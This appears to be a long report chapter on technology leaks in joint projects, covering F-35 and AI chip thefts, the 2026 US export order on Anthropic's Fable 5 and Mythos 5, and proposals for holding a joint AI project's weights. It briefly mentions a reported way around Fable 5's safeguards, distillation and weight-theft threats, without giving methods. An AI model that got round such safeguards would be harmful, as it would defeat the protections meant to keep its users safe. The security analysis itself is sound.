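Hackers carried out the largest known thefts of F-35 data without needing a disloyal employee. In April 2009 current and former American officials told reporters that hackers had broken in through the networks of two or three contractors and copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. At least one breach seemed to have happened in Turkey, and another in a second allied country. The most sensitive files were on computers with no internet connection, and Lockheed said it knew of no loss of classified information. Some officials suspected China, which denied involvement.

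In 2016 a hacker spent months inside the network of an Australian engineering firm with about 50 staff and one person looking after its computers. The firm was a subcontractor several levels below the main F-35 supplier. It had not updated a help-desk server for a year, and some of its systems still used default passwords such as "admin". The hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, other aircraft, a guided bomb and Australian ships. Australian officials said none of it was classified, but some of it was under ITAR. An export licence controls which firms may receive such data, but doesn't ensure that they keep their servers updated.

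American firms lost F-35 data as well. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, told hackers in China which files to take from American contractors, including files on the F-35. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and received 46 months in prison. Mozaffar Khazaee, a dual US-Iranian citizen, had worked on the F-35's engine at the American company Pratt & Whitney. In 2013 customs officers found boxes of his former employers' documents in a shipment to Iran labelled as household goods. He received just over eight years in prison.

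None of these cases is good evidence that the partners leaked more than American industry did. But they suggest that small suppliers were easy targets, and every partner that bargains for factory work adds more such suppliers to the project.

### Engineers who took AI and chip secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, was a software engineer at Google in California. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI supercomputers to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described the chips, the networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. At the same time he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese company and founding another.

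Google gave Ding access because his job required it, and for over a year it didn't notice what he was doing with that access. According to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024), a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China to make it look as if he was at work, and Google learned of his outside roles only after he resigned.

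A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In September Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding's theft went unnoticed for a long time even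 though it was disorganised, so a trained spy might do better.

The closest recent parallel to a leak between partners is a case in Taiwan. Chen Li-ming left the chipmaker TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment. He then persuaded former colleagues to photograph and share secrets of TSMC's most advanced process, so that his new employer could improve its machines and win more orders. TSMC noticed irregularities and reported the case in July 2025. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and fined the Tokyo Electron subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.7 million), according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Tokyo Electron said it had found no sign that the secrets had gone any further. TSMC could hardly have excluded this partner, because a chipmaker needs its equipment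 suppliers.

In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for the chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). He had sent files on setting up chip production lines to a person in Russia. Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025) notes that he used Google Drive and Telegram, and that the court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks. Border checks would not have stopped him from sending the files online.

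Citizenship is a poor guide to who will steal. Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for taking a trade secret from a California company, according to the US Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files, some on sensors that detect missile launches. In February 2026 prosecutors charged three Iranian-born engineers with stealing chip secrets from Google and other companies. *Silicon Valley engineers charged in Google trade secrets transfer to Iran* (Poddar, 2026) reported that one had become an American citizen, one was a permanent resident and one held a student visa. The deemed-export rule would have applied only to the student. Google's security systems detected one of the three and cut off her access in August 2023, according to L'Orient Today's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran*.

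Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, hid a recording device behind a television in a meeting room that executives used. Staff found the device on 30 September 2026. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secret recording and goes on trial in January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). OpenAI has found no proof that he took source code. A judge later granted him bail, citing too little evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

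The table lists only people convicted in court, except for Hall, who later all but admitted what he had done, and the unidentified hacker in Australia.

| Person | Nationality | Employer | Route | Detection | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | British, born in Germany | British atomic project | Papers and sketches to a courier | Decoded Soviet cables, then confession | Plutonium bomb design, perhaps one to two years saved |
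| Nunn May | British | Joint laboratory in Montreal | Report and samples to a Soviet officer | Soviet defector | Reactor research, some uranium |
| Hall | American | Los Alamos | Notes to Soviet contacts | Decoded Soviet cables | Second account of the plutonium bomb |
| Greenglass | American | US Army at Los Alamos | Sketches to Fuchs's courier | The courier's confession | Rough drawings of bomb parts |
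| Khan | Pakistani | Dutch subcontractor to URENCO | Copied designs and supplier lists | Colleague's warning, not acted on in time | Centrifuges for four countries |
| Hacker | Unknown | None | Outdated server at an Australian supplier | Australian cyber officials, after some months | 30 gigabytes, unclassified |
| Khazaee | American and Iranian | Pratt & Whitney | Boxes in a shipping container | Customs inspection | F-35 engine documents |
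| Ding | Chinese | Google | Personal cloud account | Google, after he resigned | Over 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers |
| Chen | Taiwanese | TSMC, then its supplier | Former colleagues' photographs | TSMC's own investigation | Secrets of its newest chip process |

### Why these cases can't give a leak rate

Los Alamos had too few known spies for a reliable comparison of British and American staff. About two dozen scientists served in the British mission there, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a known spy, a rate of roughly 4 per cent. The laboratory employed thousands of Americans, of whom at least three were spies, so the British rate was dozens of times higher. But with one case in 24 people, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true British rate runs from about 0.1 to 21 per cent, and the observed rate would have been zero if MI5 had turned Fuchs down in 1941.

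The number of spies is also uncertain. Codebreakers discovered Fuchs and Hall by reading some old Soviet messages, and nobody publicly named Seborer until 2019. A country that looks hard for spies and publicises its prosecutions, as the United States does, will appear to have more spies than one that quietly dismisses suspects. Investigators who watch Chinese or Iranian engineers most closely will also catch more of them, even if others steal just as often.

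Nobody has a good record of how many people had access and leaked nothing, or of what each could have taken. Nunn May and Fuchs would each count as one British leak, although Fuchs's was far more serious.

### Does each new country add the same risk?

Suppose that five sites hold the same secret, and that each independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them loses it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. A sixth site of the same quality raises this to 11.4 per cent, so the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of sites. But if the sixth site has a 20 per cent chance of losing the secret, the total jumps to about 28 per cent, and the newcomer accounts for more of the risk than the other five together. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

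The risk from people who volunteer their help, as Hall and Khan did, depends mostly on how many people have access, so 50 well-vetted foreigners may add no more risk than 50 extra staff at home. Hackers and intelligence services can choose where to attack, so the risk from them depends mostly on the weakest site, which may belong to a subcontractor in a country that everyone trusts.

How much can leak from a site with weak security depends on what the partners send there. Khan could take a German centrifuge design from the Netherlands because someone had sent the documents there for translation. Nunn May worked at the Montreal laboratory, which had no bomb design for him to give away. Model weights are harder to divide among sites, and a single theft from a site with a full copy can take the whole model.

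## What happened when export rules were applied to AI models?

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, so weights seem a natural target for export controls. The United States has twice tried to apply export controls to advanced models. In January 2025 it wrote a rule on weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 it went further and told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, that no foreigner could use its two newest models without a licence.

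### The rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also put some model weights on the Commerce Department's control list. The rule covered closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

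Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Officials took another 18 months to repeal it formally, removing the control-list entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A threshold of this kind lets a company tell in advance whether the rule covers its model. But it measures the computation used in training, which is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The 2025 threshold would have missed all of those models. A lower threshold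 would catch more of them, but also many models that nobody is worried about.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme.

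Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Permanent residents of the United States did not count as foreign, as under the deemed-export rule. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

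The letter required a licence and did not ban foreign users outright, but there was no time to apply for one, so the effect was the same. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter of 26 June also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. For the next four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence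 but still needed one for Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

| Group | From 12 June | From 26 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed only for Fable 5 | No licence needed |
| Listed American institutions | Both models off | Mythos 5 allowed, including for foreign staff | Both models allowed |
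| Ordinary customers worldwide | Fable 5 off | Fable 5 off | Fable 5 back on 1 July |
| The EU's cybersecurity agency | Promised access to Mythos withdrawn | No access | Mythos 5 by September |

### Two accounts of the danger

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials considered the weakness serious and asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

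The legal ground Lutnick cited was the risk that a foreign military's intelligence service would use the models. If officials believed the safeguards had failed, they had a reason to act quickly, because Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people and withdrawing it later would not have undone attacks already carried out with it.

Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that no developer could release a new model if findings of this kind justified a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by statute and based on technical facts. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*,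 a person close to the company said that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Outsiders can't settle this, because the government has not published its evaluation and most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic. The available evidence mostly favours the company. Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says researchers from the centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. Still, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

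Some observers suspected a political motive for the order to Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. But the government also asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, which OpenAI released on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Unlike that request, the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

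### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The deemed-export rule applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights and code stay on servers Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology.

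The Commerce Department had itself taken a similar view for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January of that year, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

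The government could answer that a user can extract much of a model's ability without seeing the weights. In "distillation", a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. But export law already allows a similar risk, which weakens the argument. The deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code.

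Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on what the model writes. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so if the controls cover a hacking tool, an answer that explains how to build it could be an export. But this would justify restricting only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted every use of the two models, including help with a spreadsheet. To defend that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

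### Did the department have the power?

Even if remote use is an export, Commerce needed authority to require a licence for the whole world. Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce has often sent these "is informed" letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners everywhere, including those in the United States, which is an odd use of a rule about military intelligence in certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented.

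The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the Act requires before officials identify such a technology. They also asked whether officials had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences. That may be correct about "is informed" letters, but it doesn't settle what the Act requires for emerging technologies.

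Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers who work from Canada, was building Fable 5 into its software for lawyers when it lost access to the model along with everyone else. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing that no existing export classification covers access to a model on a company's servers, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. By early December, no ruling on the order had become public.

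Commerce has not given up the power it claimed. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process set out in a 2 June executive order. Under that process, a developer can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and the developer and the government can together choose trusted partners for early access.

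The export rule of November 2026 also leaves open whether a remote user receives an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The licence is for the chips, so officials did not have to decide that question. The rule contains no equivalent requirement for people who use models remotely, and it abolished the only control-list entry written for model weights.

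### What allies lost and what they got back

At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). After the US order, ENISA learned that it would not get access. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

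French politicians from the far left to the far right treated the shutdown as proof that Europe depends too heavily on American technology, and one member of parliament called it a "kill switch". Unlike the F-35 kill switch rumoured the year before, the order to Anthropic did cut allied users off from two AI models, within hours.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that Washington was not aiming at Europe. American officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone. They had no obvious legal way to order this quickly, so they used export law, which applies only to foreigners. Americans then lost access to the models too. His argument is persuasive about the first two weeks but explains less about what followed, because from 26 June American institutions could use Mythos 5 and European ones still could not. Christakis also thinks nationality is a poor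 test of danger, since the order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

Semafor reported that American officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. A government with that worry would want to vet each foreign user separately, even in allied countries.

ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. The export controls were in force for only 18 days of that time. The parties also spent months negotiating the nature and scope of the access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Nobody needed a licence after 30 June, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the American government before giving Mythos 5 to more partners. It is not public how much of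 the wait was due to the American government and how much to ordinary bargaining.

By the time ENISA got access to Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive. Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive it either, according to an insider, although it had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra, its latest model at the time (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). These are separate arrangements between companies and agencies, and none of them gives an ally a right to future models.

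### Foreign staff inside the laboratory

Anthropic's foreign employees were in a weaker legal position than its customers. Some AI company staff work directly with model weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case of controlled technology because they are the technology itself. A court could therefore allow customers to use a model remotely and still let the government keep foreign engineers away from its weights. Such an order would also be easier for a laboratory to carry out than one covering customers, because an employer can check the nationality of its own staff.

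Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. Anthropic built and tested its new filter within 18 days, even though for most of that time its foreign staff needed a licence to use either model. The company has not said how many people this affected, or whether it would have finished sooner with their help.

Lutnick solved most of the staff problem with a single clause that covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whatever their nationality. In a joint AI project, a similar permission would also cover staff from countries outside the project, who might not be covered by a licence for its members. But Lutnick could have withdrawn the permission as easily as he gave it, and a foreign scientist deciding whether to move abroad for several years would want one that was harder to withdraw.

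Eighteen days is too short to see whether foreign researchers resign, turn down jobs or move to less sensitive work. The episode also doesn't show how long a licence for a model would take, because Lutnick relaxed the controls by letter instead of approving individual applications. Anthropic is also a private company, and its foreign users had no treaty to invoke when it cut them off. Members of a joint project could write a right of access into their founding agreement, though the space station and ITER agreements both left national export laws in force. Washington could cut off every ally at once in June 2026 by writing to one American company, because that company ran the models and held the weights.

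## Who could hold the model weights and research secrets of a joint AI project?

If one member of a joint AI project held all the model weights, it could cut off the others as suddenly as the American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign users. Giving every member a copy would let a thief target the one with the worst security. Most plans for a joint project aim for something in between, and the right arrangement depends partly on the kind of secret.

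### Weights, methods, data and test results

Model weights are the easiest of the project's secrets to lock up, because they are a computer file, which the project can keep in a few buildings while counting the copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights to the data centre that trained them and perhaps a few others, under security that another country can check. Weights are also very valuable to a thief. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues point out in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that a thief gets a finished model without paying for the research or the training, and can then remove its safeguards.

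Research secrets, which the American research institute RAND calls "algorithmic insights", are much harder to contain than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes them as scattered through source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. An engineer can give some of them away in a short conversation, and a visitor can read others off a screen. A researcher who leaves a joint AI project will take its training methods home, as British scientists took home what they had learned about the atomic bomb. If a thief has the chips and data to train models, stolen methods may help it build several, whereas stolen weights provide only one.

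Members may want to keep some training data secret from the project. A country may be unwilling or legally unable to send its health records or government files abroad. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, addresses this with *Project Tapestry*, which lets each partner train a shared model on its own computers and send back only the changed weights. But those weights can still reveal private data, because a model sometimes memorises parts of its training data. Dean Wampler, who works on Tapestry's training system, counts this among its hard problems, according to the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*.

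The project would also have to protect the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. Members would need these results before agreeing to release a model, but a full report could show an attacker what to use the model for. A summary might be enough for most members. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) even suggests showing redacted results to rival countries to reassure them.

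### From asking questions to holding a copy

The most limited form of access to a model is remote use. A member's officials and companies send questions to servers that the host controls, and the weights stay on those servers. This is enough for most everyday work, but the host can refuse a question, change the model or switch off the service. The project also takes a risk, because a member could use the answers for distillation, training its own model to copy the project's. Gekker and colleagues call distillation an open problem that would remain even if nobody could steal the weights.

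A member may also want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, for example to improve its Korean or to make it apply Dutch tax law correctly. The host can do this on its own machines, so the weights still don't have to move. But a fairly small number of examples can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. The host would therefore want to check the examples, and a member adapting the model for its intelligence service would not want to show them.

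Inspecting a model's internals means studying the calculations inside it as well as its answers. A member might ask for this if it suspected that the host had trained the model to favour the host's interests. Belfield thinks independent evaluators may need the weights. They could work in the host's building, on the host's computers, and leave without a copy. They would still learn something about how the project builds its models. They would also need proof that the model they examined was the one everybody was using.

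A member that holds a copy of the weights can run, change and inspect the model without asking anyone. The project can't get the copy back, and the project has one more site to protect from spies. The member still isn't fully independent, because it needs enough chips to run the model and relies on the project for the next model.

### Five plans for sharing a model

Belfield's plan gives the United States the most control. He proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies, modelled on the F-35 project. The computing sites would be on American soil, and American security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners.

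Under Belfield's proposal, allies could use the model remotely, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could fine-tune the model and offer it to local users. He compares the second option to a plant that ships enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. The comparison is only partly helpful, because inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but a licensed holder that secretly copies the weights still has the original to show them.

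Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, also accepts American leadership but tries to stop the United States from seizing the results. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and half of the project's computing power would be on its territory.

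To guard against an American takeover, the project would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and unlock them only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of all nine countries would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

Two other plans aim to make their members less dependent on foreign AI. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European institution with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. It would have two levels of membership and two levels of security. Full members would vote and have access to the models from the most sensitive programmes. Staff would develop these models at a central site with little outside help. Partial members would get less sensitive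 research and products that run in the cloud.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by an international group that includes several Oxford researchers, proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere, without the United States or China. Members would concentrate the work in a few core sites and avoid foreign-owned computers as far as possible. They would share jointly developed trade secrets as well as any patents, because leading AI laboratories protect their best methods mainly by not publishing them. The founders would decide later who holds the models.

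Project Tapestry does not try to keep the weights secret. Every partner receives the shared base model and owns the versions it builds from that model. The partners are universities, companies and other organisations, not governments.

| Plan | Who holds the weights | Who could cut a member off |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | American sites, and possibly a licensed holder in each allied country | The United States, unless the member has a copy |
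| MacAskill | Nine founders, each with a part of the encrypted weights | Any four founders by refusing to unlock them, or whoever uses the shutdown switches |
| Centre for Future Generations | Anyone, licensed firms or only the institution, depending on how dangerous the model is | The institution, which could restrict or expel a member |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Undecided, with licensing as an illustration | Undecided |
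| AI Alliance | Every partner | Nobody, for a model the partner already has |

For the plan without the superpowers, Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can continue to buy advanced chips, many of them from American companies. The US government could therefore slow the project through export licences, even if no American had access to the weights.

Tapestry is the only one of the five with experimental results. In September 2026 the AI Alliance reported that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained models together without moving any training data. But when the sites combined their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than its Australian partner and finished its data first, so it incorporated only a couple of the partner's updates.

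These tests were small. They show that institutions in different countries can train a model without pooling their data, but not that they can match Anthropic or OpenAI this way. The AI Alliance is working from an existing open model until it has enough data and computing power to build its own, and it doesn't plan to match the scale of the leading laboratories' models before summer 2027.

### Splitting a key among nine countries

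MacAskill's idea of weights that no single country can unlock relies on threshold secret sharing, a well-established branch of cryptography. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, a long secret number, and split the key into shares. Every member could store the encrypted file, since it is useless without the key.

The best-known method, invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. Three people each receive a different point on the line: y = 10 at x = 1, y = 13 at x = 2 and y = 16 at x = 3. Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone can't work out the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

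A curve with more bends takes more points to fix. In the general form given in *NOMAI* (2026), the secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial, and each party receives its value at a different point. To require six shares out of nine, the project would use a polynomial of degree five:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key, and the project picks the numbers a₁ to a₅ at random. Each country receives one value, from f(1) to f(9). Six values are enough to work out the six unknown numbers, including s. Five values fit every possible key equally well, so five countries that pool their shares learn nothing about it. (Real systems do the sums with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

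Unlocking the weights takes two-thirds of the shares, so if each of the nine founders holds one, any six can do it. There are 84 possible groups of six, and the United States belongs to 56 of them. It would need five partners to unlock the weights, and any six of the other eight founders could unlock them without it. Any four countries could block an unlocking by withholding their shares, because only five would remain.

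MacAskill chose five of the founders because they already share intelligence (the "Five Eyes" of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) because the chip industry depends on them. The five intelligence partners would be one share short of unlocking the weights, so the other four together would have just enough shares to stop them.

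Secret sharing also protects against theft and accidents. A spy would have to steal shares from six governments, and the project could lose three shares and still recover the key.

However, the shares don't match the votes. Under MacAskill's proposal, deploying a model or releasing its weights requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could veto either decision. So the other eight could unlock the weights without American help, but deploying the model without American agreement would break the project's rules.

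The United States might dislike this and ask for key shares in proportion to its investment, but that would defeat the purpose by letting it unlock the weights alone. It would have 52 of the founders' 67 shares, which is more than two-thirds, because the other eight founders would own only 15 per cent of the project between them.

### The machine that runs the model

Encryption protects the stored weights, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Once six founders have agreed and the key is in the data centre, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy the decrypted weights, after which they would not need the key. The United States would control the sites with half of the computing power, and Britain or Japan would have the same opportunity at any site they hosted. The shutdown switches can stop the project's own data centres but not a copy on other machines.

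A host might not have to wait for the first unlocking. The machines create the weights during training and change them constantly, so the host could copy them before the project had encrypted anything. Whoever creates the key could also keep it.

Cryptographers have partial answers to both problems. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a method in which several sites create a key together, so that no site ever holds the whole key. The sites can then do calculations on encrypted data. In a test on a statistical model of lymphoma patients, the results matched the ordinary calculation to within two trillionths. A joint project could create its key the same way. Running an advanced AI model on encrypted weights would take far more computation, because the lymphoma model has only a few parameters and an AI model has billions.

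Hardware that hides the weights from the machine's owner is more practical for now. In "confidential computing", a part of the processor that is sealed off from the rest of the computer encrypts what it keeps in memory and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A Japanese official could use that proof to check that an American data centre was running the approved model on approved software before Japan contributed its share of the key.

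Amazon, AMD, Intel and Nvidia already sell this technology, but Gekker and colleagues report a wide gap between demonstrations and everyday use. Most work so far covers models answering questions, not models in training. The protection also depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. Its designers didn't build it to withstand a long attack by a powerful state. In a joint project, the attacker might be the host government, which would have the machines in its building and could take them apart.

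Gekker and colleagues therefore want engineers to develop a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside. It would accept questions and return answers but have no command for reading out the weights. The device is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that making it resistant to tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, so they have a commercial reason to stress the threat. Their doubts about existing hardware are still credible, because they also recommend using that hardware.

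Members would have to agree on who manages the device's own security keys. In today's confidential computing, the manufacturer normally manages them, and all four companies above are American. A partner that didn't trust Washington to leave the weights alone might not trust an American chip company either.

Hardware could also give each member a veto over large training runs. Belfield describes chips that would start such a run only after every member had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Like the secure weight module, these chips need more research before a project could rely on them.

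### How secure would the sites have to be?

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and most later plans use them. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 organised criminals and disloyal staff. Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says level 5 "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" by the most capable of those agencies.

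AI companies don't publish their security levels, as a speaker notes in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. That would be real progress in two years, but not enough to stop a state. The article also cites a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company gave it to selected partners. The report doesn't show that anyone took the weights.

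Anthropic has said it will protect its weights against states by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research, but *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* doubted that the company was on track. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the American government to pay for a national effort covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

A joint project would be an obvious target for hostile states, so every site that held usable weights would need security level 4 or 5. Spies would attack the weakest site, which is a strong reason to have few sites. It is a weaker reason to put them all in the United States, because the other members would then have to trust the American government not to take the weights for itself.

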